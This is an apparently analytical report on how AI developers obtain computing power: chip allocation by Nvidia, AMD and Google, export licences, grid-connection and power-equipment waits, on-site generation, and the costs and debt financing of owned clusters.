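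Some chips are hard to reassign. The chips that serve a company's advertisements may be spread over too many sites for a frontier training run. Meta's MTIA chips suit recommendation systems much better than language models. Meta also installs five or six types of hardware a year, which it says makes work harder to move and leaves some machines underused. The laboratory's inference may be easier to move onto scattered chips than its training, and moving it would free the large clusters for training.

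New chips are the easiest to redirect because no other team is using them yet. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If a company's stock of chips grew that fast, an in-house lab that started the year with half of the chips and received every new one would end the year with more than 80% of the total.

If Meta's AI laboratory took chips from other teams, it would be competing with the advertising business that pays for it, since Meta credits its newer AI models with an 8.3% increase in ad clicks on Facebook. Google can also take chips from its cloud business, which was due to get just over half of Google's AI computing power in 2026. Contracts limit how fast it can do this, but it can turn away new customers and let old agreements expire. Anthropic is a Google cloud customer, so a decision that Google regards as internal could leave a rival developer short of computing power.

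### Why outsiders cannot count the laboratory's chips

Google's split of its computing between cloud and everything else reveals little about DeepMind's share, because DeepMind's work falls in both halves. The cloud half includes businesses' use of Gemini, and the other half includes search and advertising. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of the total. Allowing for delays in installation, Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. If DeepMind used between a third and a half of them, it had 1.3 million to 2 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, so it is unclear which of the two laboratories had more.

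Meta's figures are also hard to divide between frontier AI and recommendation systems. Outside estimates put the split at about 50-50 in mid-2025. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg then promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", and in the third quarter of 2026 the company launched Muse Wonder, which Meta (2026) calls its first frontier model. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that a "substantial amount" of computing power goes to training models, but gave no number. The two uses are also merging. Meta now runs every public Instagram post in Reels and Feed through a language model, and has begun to use the laboratory's Muse models for some of this work, so the chips involved could reasonably be counted under either Instagram or the laboratory.

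Satellite images help measure a site, but they don't show what it is used for. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* reports that the two companies' main Ohio campuses face each other across a road, where anyone can photograph the buildings. Yet until April 2026, Epoch AI assumed that five older Meta buildings in New Albany held the 129,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that an industry expert familiar with the project corrected this, and that the first tent was not for AI.

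Many sites are missing from the public record. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Gallatin* lists another 100,000 H100-equivalents for Meta, but Gallatin and Prometheus together account for only a little over a quarter of the computing power Meta owned at the end of 2025.

A promise by Meta or Google to pause its laboratory's work would be hard to check, because the company could move the chips to advertising or cloud customers and the buildings would use about as much power and cooling as before. An inspector would need the company's internal records of which jobs had run.

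## How long a new buyer waits for AI chips

A developer that wants its own cluster has to compete for chips with Meta, Google and the other hyperscalers, which order years ahead. In late 2026, a large existing customer could probably get its first chips within months and the rest over about two years. A well-funded newcomer would probably wait about a year, or longer if it has no site ready. These estimates come from the dates in announced agreements, and buyers' private terms may differ.

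Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on August 26, gives a rough measure of the shortage. Customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's revenue would double in its next financial year, which ends in January 2028. Nvidia expected to have enough supply to grow by only about 70%, which would give it about 85% of the implied revenue. In November it raised its growth forecast to 75%, which management attributed to both more help from suppliers and rising demand, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Because demand also rose, the gap may not have narrowed.

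If Nvidia spread this shortage evenly, every buyer would get most of what it wanted. But if established customers made up 80% of demand and received their orders in full, the remaining buyers would get only a quarter of the chips they asked for.

### From silicon wafer to finished rack

Nvidia designs its chips but has no factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers, in hundreds of steps that take several months. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that can supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base, with much finer connections than an ordinary circuit board allows. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the packaged chips into racks, test the racks and ship them to the data center.

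On the August call, an analyst asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to rank the worst bottlenecks. Huang replied that "our entire supply chain is challenged". Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of January 2028.

Nvidia has said more about memory than about other parts of its supply. By August, memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected, and it expected them to rise further in 2027. Its commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Nvidia's own price increases take effect in the quarter that begins in February 2027, so a buyer that waits will probably pay more.

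Nvidia has also been looking for more packaging capacity. It said on its November earnings call that it had added suppliers of advanced packaging and of the bases on which chips are mounted, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and partial translation of the call. Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that TSMC's leaders were at Nvidia's offices that week. Neither source states how much extra capacity Nvidia obtained or when it will be available.

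Server assembly can delay an order even when the chips are ready. Some early racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips overheated, and Epoch AI notes that large customers cancelled or delayed some of their orders. Nvidia began production shipments of the next generation, Vera Rubin, in August 2026, and hyperscalers put the new racks into service in about a month, half the time Blackwell took.

Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of how long production takes. At the end of July 2026, it held $32 billion of inventory, and the products it had sold that quarter had cost about $24 billion to make, so its inventory was worth about four months of production. This estimate leaves out materials that suppliers still owned, and Nvidia was building up stock for the Vera Rubin launch. But it suggests that a buyer who waits a year spends much of that time in a queue.

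Nvidia earns about $25 billion for each gigawatt of data center capacity filled with Blackwell systems and $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin. Its press release for the quarter that ended on October 25 reports data center revenue of $107.6 billion, and nearly $20 billion of that came from Vera Rubin. If the rest was all Blackwell, Nvidia shipped enough equipment for about four gigawatts in three months. At that rate, the chips for a cluster the size of Colossus 2 would take about three weeks to produce. A new buyer has to wait much longer because Nvidia has already promised that output to other customers.

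### How Nvidia chooses between customers

Nvidia has to reserve memory, packaging and factory time long before it sells a chip. By November 2026 its purchase commitments had reached $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The products it sold in the latest quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at that pace, or a shorter period if Nvidia grows as planned. Kerravala reports that some of its supply agreements extend to the end of the decade.

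Large customers make long commitments too. In August, AWS agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts. Nvidia uses forecasts like these to tell suppliers what it needs, so a customer that shared its plans a year ago probably has chips coming. Nvidia and its suppliers may not have planned for a new buyer's order.

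Nvidia told analysts in November that it charges customers uniform prices and gives priority to those with a site ready and funding in place, according to 东方财富网. So a new buyer may not be able to shorten its wait by paying more. Large orders may still get discounts, since Epoch AI assumes in its model of chip sales that hyperscalers pay less than the average customer.

Buyers need a powered site because chips in storage earn nothing while newer models replace them. Huang said in August that buyers often have to secure land, power and a building two or three years in advance. Nvidia now looks for sites itself, and has secured 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI on a campus owned by SoftBank Energy, where all the AI chips will be Nvidia's.

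Nvidia has given some of its strongest customers longer to pay, even though it could use the shortage to demand payment in advance. These customers are investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, and their large orders ship over several quarters. Buyers with weaker credit probably get stricter terms. Nvidia expects about a quarter of next year's business to come from AI labs it supports financially, and the rest from investment-grade companies or customers backed by an investment-grade company. A newcomer in neither group would probably have to prepay or find a guarantor.

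By August Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI labs. It has not publicly said that an investment moves a lab up the queue. But Nvidia can help these labs meet both of its conditions for priority without making a formal exception. Its investment gives them money to show that their orders are funded, and it can also help them find sites.

Labs are already using this support to build their own data centers. 东方财富网 quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, as attributing part of the latest quarter's growth to frontier labs that had started building their own. Nvidia expects the main labs to provide about 15% of its data center revenue this year.

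### AMD's chips and Google's TPUs

A buyer that cannot get enough chips from Nvidia does not avoid the shortage by turning to AMD or Google, because their chips also rely mainly on TSMC's factories and use the same kind of memory. One industry analyst cited by Epoch AI claimed that a shortage of Google's own chips, called TPUs, had forced the company to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs. Some developers are looking for other manufacturers. Anthropic has discussed having its own chip made in Samsung's factories, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*.

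For years Google kept TPUs almost entirely inside its own cloud. It now plans to sell them for use in customers' own data centers, but only to what chief executive Sundar Pichai called a "select group of customers", particularly in finance and frontier AI. Executives at three neoclouds, Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave, told The Information that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon. All three companies have close ties to Nvidia, but the Nebius executive also said that 99% of the company's customer demand is for Nvidia's GPUs. A new buyer that wants TPUs therefore has few sellers to approach besides Google and its partners.

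Anthropic has gone furthest in buying from several vendors. In 2026 it agreed with Google and its TPU supplier, Broadcom, to take several gigawatts of next-generation TPUs from 2027. heise's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* reports that Broadcom put the amount at 3.5 gigawatts in a filing with the US securities regulator. Anthropic also agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. Anthropic and AMD plan to have them running in 2027.

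Press reports add terms that the companies had not confirmed:

| Agreement | What the companies announced or filed | What is only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | Several gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, of which Broadcom's filing specifies 3.5 | Anthropic's total capacity will reach 5 gigawatts in the coming years |
| Anthropic and AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs, and an AMD investment of up to $5 billion | AMD may guarantee some of the debt for future data centers |
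| Google and other TPU buyers | Direct sales to selected customers | A joint venture and special purpose vehicles would lease TPUs to customers |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | A 4.25-gigawatt site for OpenAI, with Nvidia chips | Nvidia may guarantee up to $250 billion of debt for a data center in Ohio |

东方财富网 puts the total of all Nvidia's guarantees in November at $118 billion, less than half the reported $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI. If Nvidia does intend to guarantee that much, it had apparently not yet done so.

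The Broadcom agreement could give Anthropic almost as much computing power as Google had in total a year earlier. heise equates 3.5 gigawatts with 3.5 million of Google's current TPUs, but this leaves no power for cooling, networking or other equipment. If the figure covers whole sites and half of the power reaches the chips, it would run about 1.75 million TPUs, equivalent to about 4 million H100s. Google had the equivalent of 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. The next generation of TPUs will probably do more computing for the same power.

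It is unclear whether Anthropic will own these chips. Epoch AI counts all TPUs as Google's, but plans to reconsider because Broadcom intends to sell some directly to customers such as Anthropic. Buying the chips would protect Anthropic from a cutoff by Google Cloud, but if it leased them through an entity that Google had helped finance, it would still depend on the chips' owner.

Anthropic's agreement with AMD also suggests that a smaller vendor may be more flexible than Nvidia. AMD agreed to commit chips and money before the two companies had decided which data centers would hold the chips, perhaps because it has more to gain than Nvidia from a large new customer.

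Not every developer can spread its orders like this. A company whose software runs only on Nvidia chips would have to adapt and test that software before using Google's TPUs or AMD's GPUs for a large training run. Anthropic already uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, but for a less experienced company, the software work could take up much of the time it hoped to save.

### Which buyers need an export licence

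A US developer buying chips for a data center in the United States does not need an export licence. Under rules the US Commerce Department issued in October 2023, a seller needs one to ship advanced AI chips to China and a long list of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rules also cover companies with headquarters in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere. Most buyers in Europe and Japan did not need a licence under those rules. The government has changed the details several times since.

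If a chip sale requires a licence, the US government can block it even when the vendor wants to sell. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, licensed sales of the older H200 chip to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue. Nvidia's forecasts include no sales of data center chips to China. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, but EconoTimes reports that draft US rules would limit Chinese cloud providers' access to advanced chips at overseas data centers.

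### How long three buyers would wait

AWS, an established Nvidia customer, announced its order for 2 million GPUs in August 2026 and was due to start deploying them in the same quarter. Spread evenly over the eight quarters of the agreement, the order comes to 250,000 GPUs a quarter. AWS and Nvidia must have been negotiating before the announcement, so the wait for the first chips was longer than these dates suggest. AWS also already had data centers, strong credit and a place in Nvidia's plans, which a new buyer may lack.

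Anthropic signed an agreement with AMD in 2026 and expects the chips to be running in 2027, which suggests that a well-funded newcomer would wait between a few months and a year and a half. Few newcomers could negotiate from such a strong position, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. A company without that revenue or a powerful backer could easily wait into 2028.

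A newcomer could save time by taking over a site and its chip order from a company that no longer wants them. It could also buy through a server maker that already has chips on order, since much of Nvidia's hardware reaches customers this way. For a smaller cluster, it could buy second-hand chips. But if the newcomer still needs two or three years to get a building and power, faster chip delivery will not get its cluster running any sooner.

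A developer that has just been cut off by its cloud provider needs computing power immediately. If it rented everything, it has no powered site for new chips. Its products have stopped working, so its revenue falls when it needs lenders or investors to pay for a cluster. It would struggle to meet either of Nvidia's conditions for priority. Even if it found a site quickly, new chips would probably take at least a year to arrive.

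Renting elsewhere would be faster than buying chips, but Nvidia says its chips are fully in use at every cloud company it supplies. The rental price of its B300 chip has risen by more than 60% since launch. The cutoff would free many machines, but they would belong to the provider that had just refused service. Buying chips is therefore a poor way to recover from a cutoff, though it can help a developer prepare for one.

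### Whether a vendor would supply a developer after a cutoff

Whether Nvidia would knowingly sell to such a developer would depend largely on why the provider cut it off. In a purely commercial dispute, Nvidia would have good reasons to help. It described itself in August as "a neutral partner" to governments and neoclouds, and it has no cloud of its own to protect. If it had invested in the developer or guaranteed some of its debts, the developer's failure would also cost it money.

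Nvidia's largest customers might object to the sale. The top five, all hyperscalers, accounted for slightly more than half of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026. But Nvidia already sells to companies that compete with one another, so a complaint from one cloud provider would probably not stop it. Unpaid bills would be a bigger problem, because they would give Nvidia its own reason to doubt that the developer could pay.

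Nvidia would probably be much more cautious if the cloud provider had cut off the developer at a government's request or over a serious safety concern. Nvidia depends on the US government for export licences, and in November 2026 its board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. Even without a legal ban, it might not want to supply a developer that officials were trying to stop. It could avoid openly refusing by offering a delivery date in 2028, which few outsiders would question during a shortage.

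Google would have more reason to refuse, since it competes with frontier developers and has said that it will choose its TPU customers. If Google Cloud had cut the developer off, the developer could hardly count on Google to sell it TPUs for its own data center. AMD would probably be the most willing seller because it has the most to gain from another frontier customer, but it also needs US export licences and would face the same government pressure.

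## How long power and a building take

Nvidia favors buyers with a powered site, and preparing one usually takes longer than getting the chips. In the busiest US markets, connecting a large data center to the grid takes about four years, and up to seven in northern Virginia. Constructing the building can take from a few months to three years. Most of the shortcuts developers use therefore avoid or shorten the wait for a grid connection. Developers generate power on site, accept service that the utility may interrupt, or take over a site that is already connected.

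### From application to energization

To connect to the grid, a customer first applies to the local utility, giving the site's location, the power it needs and the date it wants to start. The utility usually deals with the regional grid operator on the customer's behalf. In PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to Illinois, the utility either requests new transmission service or gives notice that it is adding a customer, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), a ruling by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission.

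Engineers then study how the new demand would affect the grid, including whether lines would overload on the hottest days or after another line failed, and how the system would cope if the whole site switched off at once. SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, can require up to three extra studies for a large customer. It charges $10,000 to apply and takes a $100,000 deposit for the main study, plus $200,000 if engineers must simulate very fast electrical disturbances. FERC expects the deposits to discourage speculative requests, but they are tiny compared with the cost of a large data center, and a developer could easily pay them in several places at once.

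If the grid can't carry the load, the utility has to build substations, replace transformers or string new lines. This is often the longest step. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in one part of Virginia's grid, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment. In the last step, energization, the utility tests the connection and switches it on, often for only part of the load.

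A data center in Stafford County, Virginia, shows how long these steps can take together. Dominion, the local utility, presented the need for a new connection in December 2023 and its proposed solution in October 2025. The requested start date is July 2027, three years and seven months after the first presentation. The site would draw only 26 megawatts in its first summer, about an eighth of the 214 megawatts projected for 2029.

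### Current waits in the main regions

The average wait for a grid connection now exceeds four years in the primary US data center markets, according to figures from the property company JLL cited in Nixon's *Why Are Data Centers Waiting Years for a Grid Connection?* Nearly half of the 100 industry leaders surveyed by the consultancy KPMG reported waits of three to four years. In Data Center Frontier's *Facing the Post-AI Energy Crunch*, 44% of 149 respondents put the average above four years, though two companies that sell power equipment and services helped run that survey. These answers also mix small sites with very large ones.

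Texas used to be one of the quicker places to connect to the grid, but requests have overwhelmed its operator, ERCOT. They reached an estimated 474 gigawatts by August 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). ERCOT had been studying projects one at a time, but in 2026 it began moving them into batches. The first, "Batch Zero", covers certain loads of 75 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters.

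On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to audit proposed projects before approving any more data center connections. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects requesting a total of 200 gigawatts, more than twice the Texas grid's record demand (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center demand (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT aimed to finish by December, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

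A developer that starts looking for a Texas site now has probably missed Batch Zero. Before the pause, ERCOT expected to take applications for the next batch in summer 2027, so a newcomer would wait more than half a year to apply, and the studies and construction would follow.

Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, has the longest waits. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Dominion expected to take up to seven years to connect new sites above 100 megawatts, and JLL's 2026 figure is also seven years. Dominion works on about 10 of these large requests at a time and caps each project at 300 megawatts, according to News From The States. In September 2026, DCD reported that the board of Loudoun County, at the center of this market, had voted to pause new data center applications.

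### What federal regulators changed in 2026

The US still has no national rule for connecting large loads to the grid. The energy secretary proposed one in October 2025, but on June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to improve their procedures or justify keeping them unchanged. Its chairman said this would be faster than writing a national rule. Linklaters notes that the orders don't apply to ERCOT or to utilities outside the six regions. That leaves out much of the Southeast, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies Memphis.

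Interruptible service is the most useful change for a developer in a hurry. On June 5, FERC let SPP offer large loads up to seven years of service on whatever transmission capacity is available, while the utility finishes the upgrades or finds more generation. The customer gets power sooner but has to cut its use when the grid is short of power. SPP's large loads must also have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them remotely.

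PJM must offer a similar interim service to data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant. A site supplied mostly by its own generators could contract for less firm service from the grid and perhaps avoid the upgrades altogether, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. MISO, which runs the grid from the upper Midwest to Louisiana, planned a fast track for generators that supply a neighboring load and send no power to the wider grid, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026).

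The rules for other large loads in PJM remain unsettled. On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's own plan, which would have cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. In November, PJM proposed studying new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would be much shorter than the 22 months between Dominion's two meetings, but it would not make transformers arrive any sooner.

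### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

A large site needs transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level its equipment can use, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that connect circuits and isolate faults. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for a large power transformer, and that waits had almost doubled since 2021. Switchgear usually arrives sooner, but a site can't start running without it. A developer can order both before the utility finishes its studies, but the equipment may not fit the final design.

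Gas turbines may take even longer to get if, as Musk said, manufacturers have sold out through 2030, though a developer may be able to buy another customer's place in the queue or rent a turbine. Anthropic rents most of its computing power but has itself bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of heavy-duty gas generators for $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *How AI is powered* (2026), a study by the Better Data Center Project, which tracks data centers' energy use.

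New power plants for the grid also take years. US power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from connection request to commercial operation, according to research cited by Fortune (2026). Data center companies typically ask for power within two years.

### How on-site power shortens the wait

On-site generation lets a data center start before the grid connection is ready, as xAI's did in Memphis. Gas turbines are the most common choice for large sites. A simple-cycle turbine burns gas to spin a generator and releases the hot exhaust. A combined-cycle plant uses that exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same gas, but it is more complicated and takes longer to build. Developers in a hurry tend to choose simple-cycle turbines.

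Reciprocating engines work like very large truck engines and produce up to about 20 megawatts each. A developer can add them gradually, and one breakdown takes out only a small part of the supply. They can suit a site that is too small for a large turbine, or a developer who can't get a turbine in time.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit far less of the nitrogen oxides that air permits restrict, which can make approval easier. They also come in small units that factories can mass-produce. They usually cost more than turbines of the same capacity.

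Batteries can help a site get a grid connection, even though they generate no power. The site can run on them for short periods when the grid operator wants it to use less, which makes interruptible service easier to accept. Smoothing changes in demand, as xAI's batteries do, is also useful on the grid because SPP normally limits large loads to a change of 20 megawatts a minute. Without batteries, a one-gigawatt site would need 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

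At a large site, all the gas-fired options need a nearby pipeline with plenty of spare capacity, because a gigawatt of simple-cycle turbines at full output burns somewhat more than 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. If there isn't one, the developer has to wait for a pipeline instead of power lines. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

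Getting an air permit can use up much of the time that on-site power saves. Federal law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution, and the developer also needs time to prepare the application. A state that wants to slow data centers down can still delay those with on-site power. Texas environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits by November 18, more than three months after Abbott's order, as Rains (2026) reports in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

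### How much on-site gas power is real

Better Data Center Project counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity that data centers would secure for themselves, but many of these proposals may never be built. SemiAnalysis forecasts just over 40 gigawatts of on-site power by 2028. If that is about right, most of the 177 gigawatts will come after 2028 or not at all.

Much less capacity is running than is planned. In July 2026, xAI's plant in Southaven, one of the largest examples, could produce about 1% of the planned total. Only one of Meta's three gas plants in Ohio was supplying power that summer, though a count of plans would include all three.

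According to the same study, Anthropic had agreements for 15 gigawatts of computing capacity by October 2026, of which between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts were tied to particular sites. On-site gas would supply about 2.5 gigawatts, 80% of it from simple-cycle turbines and engines. The grid would supply the other three-quarters of the power, so even a developer with unusual buying power still has to wait in the queue for grid connections.

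Another 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants are on the way for the grid itself, according to Better Data Center Project. Their builders want many of the same turbines, which is another reason to doubt that developers can complete all the on-site plans on schedule.

### From groundbreaking to a gigawatt

Epoch AI has tried to measure how quickly the largest US data centers grow. Its study covers projects by Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, including Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate. Researchers use satellite images, permits and company statements to work out when land clearing or construction starts, when the site first operates, and when the whole site, including cooling, can draw a gigawatt.

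The start of construction is the easiest of these to observe, although clouds or a gap between images can hide it for a while. Researchers often have to infer when a data center began operating. By default, they assume it began 150 days after workers finished the roof, which allows time to fit out the interior and install racks and networks. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, they don't count the data center as operating until they see that equipment.

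The date a site reaches one gigawatt is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates a site's power partly from its cooling equipment, and the actual cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. Where it could compare its estimates with other evidence, they were off by a factor of 1.5 at most. A site's recorded power can also jump from below one gigawatt to 1.2 or 1.5 with a new permit, so the date it reached one gigawatt remains unknown.

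Many of the dates are also projections. For each milestone, Epoch AI uses the earliest date by which it expects a site to have reached it. For unfinished sites, it bases that date on companies' plans and the progress visible so far. Delays to turbines or power lines could push these dates back.

Epoch AI's separate log implies that Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of total power between April and mid-June 2026, 13 to 15 months after xAI bought the warehouse. Meta announced Hyperion, one of the slower projects, in December 2024. Epoch AI's projections imply that it will take well over three years from then to reach a gigawatt, mainly because it has to wait for a utility's new power plants.

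### New buildings, conversions and leases

An existing building saves the time needed to put up walls and a roof. Whether it saves more time depends on its electricity supply.

| Type of site | What is already there | What usually remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| New building | Nothing, or only cleared land | Construction, power, cooling and networks |
| Converted factory or warehouse | Walls, a roof and a modest power supply | A much larger supply, cooling and networks |
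| Former bitcoin mine | A large grid connection and a substation | New cooling, faster networks and often a new building |
| Leased data center | A building, power and cooling | Racks, networks and sometimes more cooling |

A conventional new building often takes the longest, as it did for Meta in Ohio, but a builder as fast as SpaceX would save little time by converting an old factory. A converted building still needs fitting out, which Epoch AI assumes takes about five months even in a hall designed for computers.

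The larger problem is that factories rarely have enough power, as xAI found in Memphis. A factory that used electricity to melt metal would be a better choice than a warehouse, because its substation and lines might support tens or hundreds of megawatts. The developer would have to check that the right to draw that power came with the property.

Former bitcoin mines have the large power connections that most developers lack, because mining companies sought out cheap power and built those connections before the AI boom. The buildings are less useful, since many are simple sheds cooled with outside air, while the newest AI racks need liquid cooling and far better networks. A developer may therefore replace the building and keep the substation. Press coverage ties Anthropic to a $4.7 billion data center lease involving Bitdeer, a bitcoin miner, and Better Data Center Project cites the lease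 as one of Anthropic's few disclosed commitments to renewable power.

Leasing a finished data center with spare power is the fastest way for a developer to install chips it owns. The landlord already has a grid connection, so the tenant may need only a few months to put in its racks. Such space is scarce, though, particularly in large blocks. Leasing a building that is still waiting for electricity saves much less time, so a developer should ask when the utility will deliver power as well as when the landlord will finish the building.

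### How the wait changes with size

The table compares three sites by the total power they would draw. The chip counts assume the same computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2, with overheads of 20 to 50%. The waits are rough estimates for a new grid connection in a busy US region.

| Total power | H100-equivalents | Treatment by grid operators and utilities | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 16,000 to 20,000 | Usually below the thresholds for large loads | Several months to two years |
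| 100 MW | 78,000 to 98,000 | A large load in most regions | Three to five years |
| 1 GW | 780,000 to 980,000 | Far above every threshold | Five years or more for full power |

A 20-megawatt site may be able to use spare capacity at an existing substation. It is below the 50-megawatt threshold FERC suggests for treating a customer as a large load, and below the thresholds of 75 at ERCOT and 100 at Dominion. SPP's extra studies, however, start at 10 megawatts for sites that connect at 69 kilovolts or less. A site this small can also run on a few engines. With current chips, it could hold nearly as much computing power as one of the two clusters Meta announced in 2024. That is enough for serious research, but far less than frontier developers now use.

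At 100 megawatts, a site needs its own substation and probably a large transformer. Dominion's longest waits apply only above 100 megawatts, so a developer in Virginia might save years by asking for 95. Splitting a larger project into several small applications might not work, because Dominion adds up the buildings on a campus. Separate sites in different towns would avoid that rule, but linking them for a single training run is much harder than linking machines in one place.

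A gigawatt site is more than three times Dominion's limit for a single project, and few places have that much unused power. The developer has to supply its own new generation, wait for the utility to build it, or do both in stages. A newcomer ordering turbines now would probably need at least three years to reach a gigawatt, more than twice as long as xAI took. It could switch on the first 100 megawatts much earlier with engines or a partial grid connection.

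## What an owned cluster costs and who pays for it

At the prices xAI paid for Colossus 2, the first 100 megawatts of a new site would cost nearly $4 billion, and a gigawatt almost ten times as much. Very few AI developers have that much money to spare. Anthropic, xAI and Meta have all had outside investors pay for chips or buildings, which the companies then lease. A developer that does this no longer depends on the cloud provider, but it runs its models on equipment that someone else owns.

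### From Colossus 2 to a smaller cluster

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 2, at its mid-2026 size, at $35.8 billion. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $32,000 per H100-equivalent. At these rates, a cluster with 100 megawatts of IT power would cost about $3.8 billion and hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents.

Scaling down like this is only approximate. Epoch AI's cost estimate stays close to $38 billion per gigawatt at every stage of Colossus 2, including the expansion projected for 2027. The estimate seems to assume a roughly fixed price per unit of capacity, so it can't show whether large sites are cheaper per gigawatt. A small buyer probably pays more for each chip and spreads the cost of a substation and network design over fewer chips. But it can avoid some costs, for example by leasing a finished hall.

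Chips account for most of the cost. The debt raised for five data centers under construction for Anthropic totals $15.2 billion for 1,428 megawatts of IT power, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. If the building, power and cooling at Colossus 2 cost about the same, they make up nearly 30% of its total cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, which leaves $27 billion for chips and networking. Nvidia estimates about $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell systems, the generation that Colossus 2 uses. The building share is less certain, because the five sites' debt ranges from under $8 billion to over $13 billion per gigawatt and may not cover the full construction cost.

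A developer buying now would pay more. Nvidia earns about $40 billion per gigawatt for its newer Vera Rubin systems. *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) describes a plan to spend $60 billion on about 1.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs, which suggests that they cost about the same. Including the building, the total is around $50 billion per gigawatt, though the newer chips do more computing with the same power.

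### How investors paid for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the financing of an early part of this expansion, a $50 billion plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year.

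The largest piece is $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. Anthropic first committed to lease the systems for five years. A special purpose vehicle, AI XPV Platform, then borrowed against that commitment from funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, from Blackstone, and from several banks. The vehicle buys the systems, leases them to Anthropic, and uses the rent to repay the debt with interest. The systems serve as collateral in case Anthropic stops paying.

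Investors hand over the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt grows as the collateral does. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution* (2026), an announcement by Apollo's lawyers, Latham & Watkins, describes the capital as "committed", so investors presumably cannot withdraw just because they become nervous about AI.

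The debt comes in three tranches, which differ in who gets repaid first and in what happens after a default:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repayment after a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasuries | Before B, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2, with no outside support |

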